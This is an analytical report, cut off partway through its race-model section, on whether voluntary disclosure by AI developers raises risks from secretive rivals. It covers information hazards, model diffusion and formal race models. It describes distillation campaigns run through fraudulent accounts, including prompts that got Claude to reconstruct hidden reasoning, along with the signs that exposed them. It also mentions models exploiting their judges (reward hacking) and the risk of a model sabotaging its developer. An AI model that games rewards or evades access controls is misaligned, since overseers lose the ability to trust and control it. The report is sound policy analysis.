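# Can voluntary transparency by some AI developers raise the risk posed by secretive ones?

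## What developers can disclose and how it could reach a secretive rival

Voluntary transparency means disclosure that no law requires. An AI developer may disclose its methods, what its models can do, how it tests them, what has gone wrong, or what it plans next. It may do this in a technical paper, in the "system card" that accompanies a new model, in a safety policy or in an incident report, and sometimes it releases the model itself. Laws in California and the European Union now require some of these disclosures. Frontier developers are the companies and state projects whose AI is at or near the highest current level of capability. Much of what outsiders know about them still comes from voluntary disclosure.

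Developers that publish little can still read what others publish. A public report on a model's dangerous abilities is available to rival developers and attackers as well as to governments, academic researchers and the general public. A rival may find a training method worth copying, or evidence that it has fallen behind. An attacker may find an unfixed weakness. A careful company's openness could therefore make a secretive and less careful one more dangerous. It could also help the secretive company avoid an accident, or give everyone else time to prepare for one. Which effect is larger depends heavily on what the careful company disclosed.

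The philosopher Nick Bostrom named this worry in *Information Hazards* (2011). He defined an information hazard as a risk that arises from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. *Types of information hazards*, a summary of Bostrom's scheme on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists several types. Specific data can be hazardous, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. A general idea can be hazardous even without the details. Drawing attention to something can also raise the risk, even when it is already known.

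An AI developer can produce all of these. Anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, can run and alter the model, so releasing them is like publishing the pathogen's sequence. The news that a training approach works may be hazardous as an idea, even without the details. A safety report that singles out one danger from a long list of familiar ones draws attention to it. A company can therefore withhold every technical detail and still pass something useful to a rival.

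### Bostrom's kinds of openness

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom treated openness as several separate dimensions, each a matter of degree. A developer can be open about its source code, its science (algorithms and research insights), its data, its safety techniques, its capabilities and expectations of progress, or its goals, plans and governance.

Bostrom considered more openness desirable in the near term for practically all of them. Software and knowledge of algorithms are non-rival goods (one person's use leaves no less for anyone else), so free release spreads current techniques at low cost. He considered the objection that openness weakens the incentive to invest in research, and thought it applied most strongly to a general rule that pushes every developer to open up. When one laboratory opens up on its own, the others keep their incentives,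 and he judged it plausible that progress speeds up. However, he also cited an economic model in which even a philanthropic gift of research crowds out enough private work to slow growth.

Bostrom based that near-term verdict largely on the long record of economic gains from automation, and he placed the gravest dangers in a later period of far more advanced systems. The verdict now looks dated, because by mid-2026 the two periods had begun to overlap. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos model found thousands of previously unknown software vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for them without human guidance.

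His long-term verdicts differ by kind:

- **Science and source code.** Here he saw the main danger. If every developer has the same algorithms, only computing power and data still separate them, and more of them end up close to the front. A leader in that position cannot easily stop. Suppose that making a finished system safe takes six more months of work, or that the safe version runs a hundred times slower. A leader with a long head start can accept that cost. A leader with a short one hands first place to somebody less careful. Bostrom thought this tightening of the race mattered more than any general speed-up, which he expected to be modest.
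- **Data.** He names it as a kind of openness but gives it no separate verdict. His argument about code suggests one: if data is among the few things that still separate rivals once algorithms are common property, sharing it should tighten the race further.
- **Safety techniques.** Openness is "unambiguously good", provided it does not spill over too much into the other kinds.
- **Capabilities and expectations.** The effect is mixed. Governments and the public can prepare better, but in some models of the race the competitors run harder.
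- **Goals, plans and governance.** Openness is generally welcome. Competitors who expect to share in a rival's success have less reason to sacrifice safety in order to beat it.

Commenting on an earlier version of the paper in *Clopen AI*, Krakovna (2016) sorted the list into technical information (papers, data, code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the make-up of ethics boards). She read Bostrom as favouring openness about strategic information in both the short and long term. Papers and data seemed to her less dangerous to share than code, because it is hard to reconstruct a working program from a paper. She also suggested publishing the part of a program that specifies a system's goal and withholding the part that makes the system good at achieving it.

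Bostrom mostly asked whether more openness would be good for the world in general, so his conclusions need some adjustment when only some developers are open. His best long-term argument for technical openness is that outsiders improve safety work, because people fool themselves more easily about the safety of what they are building than about its power. But outsiders can examine only the open projects. A secretive rival gets the open developers' algorithms without any outside scrutiny of its own work, though it may copy fixes that result from scrutiny of the open projects.

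### Secretive about what?

A company can be open about some things and secretive about others, so sorting whole companies into the two groups does not work well. The Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its V4 models in April 2026 under a free and open-source licence. In the accompanying model card, DeepSeek (2026) gives the size of the larger version (1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at any step), explains the changes to its architecture and names the optimiser, the algorithm that adjusts the weights during training. The card describes the training data only vaguely, as public material from the internet, licensed data sets, and question-and-answer pairs that come mostly from the company's own researchers. It has no section on safety testing. The Future of Life Institute had seven outside experts grade nine companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026. It found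 no published safety framework (a company's policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them) from DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud or Mistral.

OpenAI and Google, by contrast, disclose more about safety than about how their flagship models are built. Both publish safety frameworks and results of dangerous-capability tests, and the same experts gave OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B- for information sharing, against DeepSeek's D-. But Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on 100 items of disclosure, gave OpenAI and Google zero in the category that includes a flagship model's size and architecture. OpenAI has, however, released open-weight models, its first since 2019 according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

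Developers differ even in what they disclose about how a model is supposed to behave. Anthropic, which sells access to its flagship models but does not release their weights, is the only one of the nine companies to publish both its system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before any user types) and a specification of intended behaviour. OpenAI publishes a specification, xAI publishes some of its prompts, and the other six publish neither. Alibaba Cloud has no safety framework, but the graders judged it more forthcoming than its peers about its models' tendency to misbehave.

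Developers that release their models' weights vary widely in how much else they disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, the paper behind the Stanford scores, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) found that IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 out of 100, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 30. A few companies are secretive about almost everything. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney, which scored 14 each, shared nothing about their training data, their models' risks or how they reduce those risks. Even so, the Future of Life Institute counts xAI among the five companies that have published a safety framework.

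The average score in the Stanford index fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but much of that drop may come from changes to the index, since Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made several of the others stricter. Participation is clearer evidence of a decline in transparency. In 2024, 74% of the companies they approached agreed to submit a report, compared with only 30% in 2025.

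A developer can also disclose more to an outside evaluator than to its competitors. Anthropic gave METR, which evaluates AI models, an unredacted report on the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work, and published a redacted version, according to METR's review (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that the companies use internally.

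A developer that publishes nothing about safety may still be working on it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) found few mentions of safeguards against tampering in open-weight developers' technical reports. It offers three explanations: the developers don't use such safeguards, they use them without reporting them, or few good ones exist yet. Chinese companies must also file their algorithms with regulators and carry out security assessments before release, so a firm that publishes little may still disclose a good deal to the state. These requirements may not be very reassuring, however, because the Future of Life Institute found no binding national rule in China that explicitly addresses the extreme risks of frontier models.

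### An accounting of the risk

To compare the effects of a disclosure it helps to split the risk from a secretive developer into three factors:

Risk = (chance that it reaches a dangerous capability) × (chance of an accident or misuse once it has, given its care) × (damage, given everyone else's defences)

Care here means the effort a developer puts into safety rather than speed. The figures below are invented. A damage of 1 is the harm an accident would do with today's defences in place.

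| Case | Reaches capability | Accident or misuse | Damage | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No disclosure | 0.4 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.040 |
| Disclosure speeds the rival but improves defences | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.0375 |
| The same, and the rival's care also falls | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 0.045 |

In the second case, the rival becomes a quarter more likely to succeed and the damage falls by a quarter, so the risk ends up slightly lower than it started (1.25 × 0.75 is about 0.94). In the third, the chance of an accident rises by two percentage points, and the risk ends up an eighth higher than with no disclosure. The break-even point is an accident chance of about 10.7%. With these numbers, a slip in care that raises the chance of an accident by less than one percentage point is enough to cancel the whole benefit, and an outside observer would be unlikely to detect a slip that small.

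Published code mostly helps a secretive rival build more capable AI. News of a competitor's capabilities may lead the rival to hurry, which can change both how capable its AI becomes and how likely it is to cause harm. A published safety technique should make harm less likely if the rival adopts it. A report of a security flaw helps defenders reduce the damage, but it also helps anyone who wants to misuse the rival's model until defenders have acted on it.

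The calculation treats the factors as independent, but a rival that arrives a year earlier faces defences that have had a year's less work, so speed affects the third factor as well as the first. The calculation also omits the open developer's own risk, which outside scrutiny may well lower. A company deciding whether to publish would have to consider that too.

The first row is a harder problem because its 0.4 chance for the rival assumes that the rival learns nothing without the disclosure. A rival can also learn from leaks, from staff who change employers, or from distillation (training its own model on the outputs of someone else's). Disclosure should therefore be compared with what the rival would have learned anyway. If those other channels would have raised its chance to 0.48 while the open developer stayed silent, the risk without disclosure is 0.48 × 0.10 × 1 = 0.048, and publishing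 carries less risk even in the case where care falls. This assumes that the leak reaches the rival and not the defenders, which seems fair, since an engineer who takes a method to a competitor does not usually tell the defenders about it. The benefits should be discounted in the same way, so disclosure deserves little credit for a fix if defenders would have found the flaw themselves within weeks.

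Bostrom argued that algorithms a developer publishes long before the dangerous stage would probably have spread by then even without publication, so early openness does little harm, and a project could start open and close later. But he noted that a developer free to close later cannot use its current openness as a believable promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the leading closed models less than a year ahead of the leading open-weight ones on prominent benchmarks, which suggests that keeping a method secret often delays rivals by months. But that gap was measured while the leading developers were publishing a fair amount and selling access to their models. If they stopped, it might widen, and nobody has a good estimate of by how much.

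## How published research and released models shorten a rival's path

A rival that can read another developer's research can skip part of its own. How much it skips depends on what the developer disclosed. At the least, the rival learns that something can be done. The developer may also reveal its method or the approaches that failed, and it may release the artefact itself, usually a model's weights. Each kind of disclosure saves a different part of the work of catching up, and not every rival can use all of them.

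### Proof, method, failures and the artefact

A rival that learns an approach works knows where to spend its money. The best-documented example is GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI described in May 2020. Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of nine case studies from 2022, traced how others caught up with it. DeepMind trained a better model, Gopher, within seven months. DeepMind and Google already had the engineers, data and computing power, but they had not realised how useful such a model would be, or how predictably language models improve with size. Rethink Priorities ranked publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up its imitators, ahead of donated computing power and open-source training tools. It estimated that if OpenAI had kept the results to itself, another developer would have needed about six months to find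 them independently, with a 90% range of one to 18 months.

Proof that something can be done helps rivals more when it comes with a rough outline of how. In late 2020 DeepMind showed that its AlphaFold 2 system could predict the shapes of proteins, but it gave only a high-level account of the design. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a small academic team built an imitation, RoseTTAFold, within seven months. It scored about 80% on a standard accuracy test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90%. The details DeepMind withheld probably explain some of the gap, though the academics also used roughly half as much computing power.

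Published methods vary widely in how much they save a rival. Rethink Priorities estimated that publishing all of a model's hyperparameters, the settings its developer chooses before training, saves a replicator only 8% of the computing cost. Insights into how to train can save much more. In 2022 DeepMind published new scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size and the amount of text it learns from, and anyone who followed them could match GPT-3 for about a third of the computing cost. Training code falls somewhere in between, and its value depends on who uses it. The lack of open code delayed EleutherAI, a volunteer research group, by an estimated two months on its GPT-NeoX-20B model, and delayed Meta by two weeks on a much larger one.

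Knowing what failed could be worth more to a rival than knowing the settings that worked, because experiments take up so much of the money. GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million in computing, out of an estimated $49 million for the whole project. According to Epoch AI, the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI (also called Z.ai), which are followers in the field, also use much more computing power on experiments than on final runs. A list of failed experiments would reduce a rival's spending, but developers seldom publish one. A successful recipe provides some of the same benefit, because the rival no longer has to try the alternatives.

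Weights save recipients the most work and require the least from them. By late 2022, only companies with more than $10 million in capital, or partnerships that included one, were publicly known to have built a model of GPT-3's kind. Running one was far easier. Rethink Priorities estimated that the computing to run BLOOM, an openly released model of similar size, would cost $240 a day, and that one strong computer science graduate could set it up in three months. Weights also give a rival developer a head start, because fine-tuning (further training on a chosen task) takes far less computing power than training from scratch. But access to weights doesn't show a rival how to build the next model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, listed Chinese access to American open models among the risks to national security, but said it was unclear how far those models help other countries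 develop their own.

### Absorptive capacity

Economists call a firm's ability to recognise and use outside knowledge its absorptive capacity. Bostrom pointed out that firms do original research partly to build this capacity, and that copying takes time and effort even when the idea is freely available. In AI, absorptive capacity consists mostly of skilled people and computing power, and a developer with plenty of one can manage with less of the other. Rethink Priorities estimated that replicating GPT-3 in 2022 on a total computing budget of $2 million would have taken the talent and hardware of the top three to seven laboratories. It estimated that with $10 million, which would have covered the cost of mistakes, about four people with a combined two years of relevant experience would have been enough.

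OPT-175B, Meta's deliberate replication of GPT-3, appeared 23 months after the original, even though OpenAI had published the architecture, training process and hyperparameters. Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, a seventh of what GPT-3's cost, because chips had improved and others had released useful software and insights in the meantime. Meta's core team had 11 people, compared with OpenAI's 25.

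A capable rival therefore gains most from proof that a method works and least from the details, which it can work out itself. A weaker group gains more from code and settings, if it can afford to train a model. The secretive developers most likely to reach a dangerous capability are the capable ones, who might benefit from learning which lines of research work but will not gain much from published code.

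Computing power also limits how fast a rival can catch up. Epoch AI argues that even a rival that fully understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months to train its own, while the leader kept improving. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and Epoch doubts that copied ideas can make up a tenfold gap. Richer developers also read their rivals' papers, and some innovations, such as the transformer (the neural-network design behind nearly all language models), yield larger gains at larger scale. Publishing such an innovation could therefore widen a leader's advantage.

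### GPT-2: nine months of delay

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it published a paper and the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It held back the rest for fear that people would use them to write fake news, impersonate others by email or flood social media. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million version in August and the full 1.5-billion version in November (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*). OpenAI meant to use the nine months to study misuse and to give other people time to prepare.

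Students replicated the largest model well before November. Connor Leahy, at the Technical University of Munich, described his effort in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*. He had planned to release his model but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Two master's students at Brown University released theirs in August. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that the cloud computing, which Google provided, was worth about $50,000. The two students had no previous experience with language models. They couldn't find out exactly how OpenAI had filtered its training text, and OpenAI did not answer their questions, but their model predicted text about as well as OpenAI's on most data sets.

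OpenAI's paper had shown that such a model could be built and described its design, which left the weights and the data as the main things to recreate. The students also borrowed code and settings from Grover, a similar model from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI. OpenAI's caution therefore kept comparable weights offline for about six months, and another group's openness helped end that delay. By November, Solaiman and colleagues had acknowledged that "security through obscurity" could no longer work once OpenAI had described the model and released a smaller version.

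They also found no significant move towards misuse on the public forums they watched, though they could not see what governments or skilled criminals were doing. The episode therefore shows how quickly others can rebuild a withheld model, but it provides little evidence of how much harm the delay prevented.

Rebuilding GPT-2 has since become much cheaper. In a note reproduced by Willison (2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy estimated that GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, and that he could beat its score for about $73 in January 2026. Withholding an expensive model's weights can keep it out of most people's reach for a while, but not for many years.

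### GPT-4: results without a recipe

OpenAI gave rivals much less to work with when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Its technical report left out the model's size, the hardware, the computing power used in training, how the data set was built and the training method. OpenAI cited competition and safety as reasons. The report described the model only in outline, as a transformer trained to predict text from public and licensed data and then adjusted with human feedback, but it did include test results.

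Google and Anthropic released models roughly as capable as GPT-4 nine to twelve months after it came out. Meta released the weights of a comparable model, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4. The gap between GPT-3 and Meta's OPT-175B was longer, at 23 months, even though OpenAI had disclosed far more about GPT-3. The comparison is crude because investment in AI soared after ChatGPT launched in late 2022, and more money helps rivals catch up faster. Still, it suggests that OpenAI's secrecy about how it made GPT-4 was not a great obstacle to well-funded rivals.

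OpenAI's well-funded rivals already had much of what they needed. OpenAI had published its work on human feedback before it became more secretive, and DeepMind had published its scaling laws. Withholding the remaining details may have preserved a few months of OpenAI's lead over these rivals, but probably not much more.

Over a longer period, better methods have greatly helped developers with less hardware. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's V3.2 model of December 2025 used about a fifth of GPT-4's training compute and scored about 20 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. That difference is well over twice the gap between the best open-weight and closed models in early 2026. DeepSeek developed some of those methods itself and took others from the literature, and nobody has measured how much of the gain came from each.

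### o1 and R1: a hidden method and a published one

On 12 September 2024, OpenAI introduced o1, its first "reasoning" model, which writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1 was trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and that it scored among the top 500 US students in a mathematics qualifier. OpenAI did not explain the training in usable detail. It also hid the model's raw reasoning from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons. Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, took this to mean that OpenAI wanted to stop rivals from training on the reasoning.

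Several developers had their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, four months after o1. Epoch AI estimated that R1 took about a tenth of o1's training compute, though its figure for o1 is speculative. Epoch also repeated a rumour that Anthropic reproduced the technique within about two weeks of o1's announcement. OpenAI had presumably finished o1 some time before announcing it, so its true lead was longer than these intervals. Even so, strong rivals seem to have needed only a good result and a one-sentence description of the approach to build their own versions.

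DeepSeek, by contrast, published its recipe. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its researchers described an experimental version called R1-Zero, which they trained as follows:

1. Give the model a problem with a checkable answer, such as a mathematics question or a programming task.
2. Have it write 16 answers.
3. Score each answer with simple rules: one reward for a correct result, another for putting the reasoning in the required format.
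4. Compare each score with the rest of the group, and adjust the model to make the better answers more likely.

The comparison in the last step is a short formula. If answer *i* earns the reward *r*, its advantage *A* is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose four of the 16 answers are correct, a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and all 16 follow the format. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the model more likely to use the reasoning that led to the few correct answers, without DeepSeek needing human-written examples of reasoning. Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

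DeepSeek's researchers also gave the learning rate, the length limits and the batch sizes, and they disclosed some of what went wrong. For reasoning tasks, they avoided using a second neural network to judge answers, because a model in large-scale training learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, a problem known as reward hacking. For general tasks, which did need such a judge, they used it only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Without these disclosures, a rival could have used a lot of computing power to learn either lesson.

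Even so, the leading American companies learned little from R1 about how to build a reasoning model. OpenAI had already built one, and others were close behind. The release mainly helped smaller and later developers, who received a working method, the weights, and several smaller models that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs. It also changed some companies' policies. Epoch AI notes that several Chinese developers followed with open models, and that Baidu, which had been committed to closed ones, cited DeepSeek when it changed its policy.

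### Distillation through ordinary access

A rival with ordinary access to a model can also distil it. Any developer that sells access runs this risk, even if it publishes nothing.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling its Claude models through more than 16 million exchanges, using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It also says that when it released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee in February 2026 that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions to harvest outputs systematically.

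The evidence comes from companies that compete with the ones they accuse. Anthropic also supports export controls on advanced chips and presents its findings as an argument for them. None of the three Chinese companies had responded publicly when TechInformed covered the story. Still, Anthropic described specific evidence. It said it had matched account data to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, and had matched MiniMax's campaign to that company's product plans.

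Epoch AI calculates that DeepSeek needed about 4 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) to distil R1 into smaller models. At roughly 10,000 tokens per exchange, MiniMax could have collected 100 billion from Claude, enough to make a real difference to its later training. By the same arithmetic, DeepSeek would have collected about 1.5 billion. That looks like a supplement to its own research, although DeepSeek used some of its prompts to have Claude grade answers, and grades may be more useful per token than ordinary text.

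Distillation has limits. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter distilled model scored 72.6% on AIME, close to R1's own 79.8%, but the 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the computing a follower needs by several times, though probably not ten times, and that the follower must still do its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get a model that reasons well across many kinds of task. A developer with R1's published training methods can therefore do more with Claude's answers than one without them.

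Hiding a model's reasoning makes distillation harder but doesn't prevent it. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning that might have led to an answer it had already given, and that Moonshot later also tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning.

A rival that can start learning from a new model the day after release can copy many of the model's skills without knowing how the developer produced them, so a technical paper gives it less extra help. The paper matters more to a rival that wants to do more than copy, or that cannot get access to the model.

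### Staff, leaks and spies

People carry knowledge that papers leave out, including which experiments failed. Several of GPT-3's creators left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021, and they didn't need a publication to learn how GPT-3 worked. But staff moves don't reliably help the follower, because the richest developers can hire knowledgeable people away from everyone else. Epoch AI estimates that junior researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. It also finds that the great majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

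Leaks can quickly undo a cautious release plan. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as an online service and planned to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the service opened, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

Early in the nuclear age, the Soviet Union had both published and stolen documents about the US atomic bomb project. On 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government published an account of the project by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth. The Smyth Report covered the basic physics and the main industrial routes to bomb material, but left out how to set off a plutonium bomb by implosion. The Soviet government translated the report and printed about 30,000 copies.

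Soviet leaders already had better information on many points. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who spied for them, had passed on a description of the plutonium bomb before the Smyth Report appeared. But the authorities let very few people see stolen papers, while any engineer on the project could read the published report. Michael Gordin gives the report considerable weight for this reason in his history *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009). An attempt to censor the report also backfired. A later edition dropped the first edition's remark that fission products can "poison" a reactor and shut it down, and Soviet readers who compared the two noticed the omission.

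In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway estimates that espionage saved the Soviet project perhaps a year or two, and he treats uranium supply as the main limit on its speed. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the report. Hiroshima had already proved that a bomb would work, and spies had supplied the details of the design, so the report probably helped mainly by giving thousands of people a common outline of the task. Advanced chips are a somewhat similar constraint on AI, but a thief can run stolen model weights on rented hardware, while a stolen bomb design was useless without uranium.

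### How far the followers trail

If followers stayed close to the leading companies because of published methods, the gap should have grown as those companies stopped publishing them. Measurements of the gap mostly compare closed models with open-weight ones, many of them Chinese. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months on its index. It put the lag at four months for the period from January 2026, and *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) called this a slight widening.

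Other measures disagree about both the size and the direction of the change:

- *How far behind are open models?* put the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks, but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. It found the smallest gap around January 2025, when R1 came out.
- yaroslavvb, in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, used a different index and found that the gap peaked at nearly ten months in December 2024, then shrank to between two and three and a half.

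The first result suggests that open-weight developers look closer than they are on tests they can prepare for. The two dates conflict less than they seem to, because R1 arrived only a month after the peak and could have closed much of the gap by itself. The trends since then do conflict, and the choice of tests probably explains much of the difference.

The gap appears somewhat larger in cyber capabilities, where the danger is more immediate. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, trailed the best closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for earlier open models. The US government's evaluators at CAISI agreed that it was probably the strongest open-weight model for cyber work at its release, but judged it significantly weaker than the best closed American models. By October, GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six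 to seven months behind on a separate cyber index listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

A lead can also shrink quickly. In May, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities (Axios, *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Ten weeks later, Moonshot released a model that rivalled the best from Anthropic and OpenAI on key benchmarks. Those were not cyber tests, so the release does not refute his estimate, but the practical gap in other work has clearly narrowed. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody did economically valuable work with R1, whereas GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can handle many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic rich.

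None of this shows that publishing less has widened the gap. Since 2023, the leading American companies have said little about how they train their flagship models, yet their followers are still only months behind. Distillation, staff moves, the followers' own research and the papers they publish for one another can all make up for the leaders' missing papers. The gap might be smaller if the leaders had kept publishing, but on these figures by a few months at most.

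The measurements compare only released models, so they exclude any models the leaders keep for internal use and any developer, such as a military project, that neither publishes nor releases anything. Such a developer could be far behind the public frontier or close to it, and it can read everything the others publish.

### What speeds a rival most

The most useful disclosure for a capable, well-funded rival is convincing evidence that an unexpected approach works. Such evidence saves about six months, according to the GPT-3 estimate. A major insight into training can save as much time if the rival would not soon have found it. Hyperparameters, code and data sets save such a rival weeks, and a weaker one months. Weights are most useful to those who could not have trained the model at all, and less useful to a rival that already has a comparable model. Rethink Priorities, whose main concern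 was who gets to build the most advanced AI, likewise ranked algorithmic insights first among the things developers should be careful about publishing, trained models third and training code last.

Once a company sells access to a model, rivals can buy it and test what the model can do. Announcing the model's results therefore tells them little that they wouldn't have learned within days. Announcing results from an unreleased model tells them more, because they have few other ways to get those results.

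Most descriptions of safety practice do little to help a rival build a more capable model. OpenAI published the terms on which it shared GPT-2 with outside researchers, who had to report on their work every four weeks and submit papers for a safety review 30 days before sending them to a publisher. Those terms don't help anyone train a better model, and neither does an account of who approves a release, which dangers a company tests for, or what would make it stop. DeepSeek's researchers described how they trained a model to recognise unsafe answers, using 106,000 labelled examples. Copying this method would make a rival's product safer but hardly more capable.

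Safety and security disclosures sometimes help rivals too. DeepSeek's warning about reward hacking is a safety finding, but it also saves competitors from wasting a training run. A report on dangerous capabilities may contain the first public proof that a model has them. In a security report, Anthropic listed shared payment methods and synchronised traffic among the signs that exposed DeepSeek's accounts, so the next distiller knows what to vary.

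## How knowledge of a rival's position changes the care developers take

A developer can learn how close it is to a rival from the rival's published results, even if they reveal nothing about how to build the model. It may skimp on safety work to get ahead if it is almost level with the leader, but see no point in rushing if it is far behind. Several formal models of these reactions build on *Racing to the Precipice* by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), a technical report that *AI & Society* published in 2016.

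### A race in which safety costs speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. Only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of a disaster. A disaster is equally bad for everyone.

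A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. When *e* = 0, a team does not mind who wins, and when *e* = 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Now suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and call the leader's advantage *D*. The leader wants the highest safety that will not tempt the other team, the laggard, to overtake it:

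1. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the laggard can overtake only by choosing a safety below *s* − *D*, because it has to make up the leader's advantage.
2. A laggard that overtakes therefore has a chance of success just under *s* − *D*, and that is also its expected payoff.
3. A laggard that stays behind expects (1 − *e*)*s*, because the leader succeeds with probability *s*.
4. Overtaking pays if *s* − *D* is greater than (1 − *e*)*s*, which means if *s* is greater than *D*/*e*.

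The leader's safety level can therefore be at most *D*/*e*, and the risk of disaster is 1 − *D*/*e*. If *D* is at least *e*, the leader can take every precaution and the risk is zero.

When enmity *e* is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives an 80% risk of disaster, and a lead of 0.9 gives a 10% risk. If the leader in the first case chose a safety level of 0.5, the laggard could overtake it with a safety level just under 0.3. The laggard would accept the resulting 70% risk of disaster because losing is worth nothing to it. Halving enmity to 0.5 lowers the two original risks to 60% and zero.

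### Why more information can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compared situations in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. They thought AI researchers at the time were close to the first situation, because organisations knew what money and talent they had but not how hard the problem was.

Capabilities in the model fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, with equal probability. A larger *µ* makes differences in capability more important and corner-cutting less useful. Their formulas give these average risks for two teams:

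| Enmity and range of capability | Nobody's capability known | Only own capability known | Everyone's capability known |
|---|---|---|---|
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Ignorance is always the safest of the three, so information about capabilities can be a hazard even when nobody misuses it. Whether it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities as well as their own depends on the case. When a team knows only its own capability, it has reason to cut corners only if it is weak, and a weak team wins only if its rival is weak too. When everyone's capability is public, a strong team also cuts corners if its rival is close behind. As *µ* grows, closely matched pairs become rare more slowly than pairs of weak teams, so publicity looks worse in the second row. In the third row, enmity is lower and a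 lead of 0.5 is enough for full safety, so many leaders can stop cutting corners once they know they have that lead.

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams should share more information when enmity and *µ* are both low, and less when either is high. They also noted that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust they would need to make a safety agreement.

### Decisiveness

In this model the slightly better team always wins, which gives a team that is nearly level an enormous reason to cut corners. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They called a team's capability minus its safety its performance, *k*, and gave team *i* this chance of beating team *j*:

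Chance that *i* wins = exp(*m* *k*ᵢ) / (exp(*m* *k*ᵢ) + exp(*m* *k*ⱼ))

The number *m* is the race's decisiveness. At *m* = 0, each developer is equally likely to win, whatever its performance. As *m* rises, a small lead in performance gives a developer a larger chance of winning, and as *m* grows without limit, the model becomes the one that Armstrong and colleagues studied.

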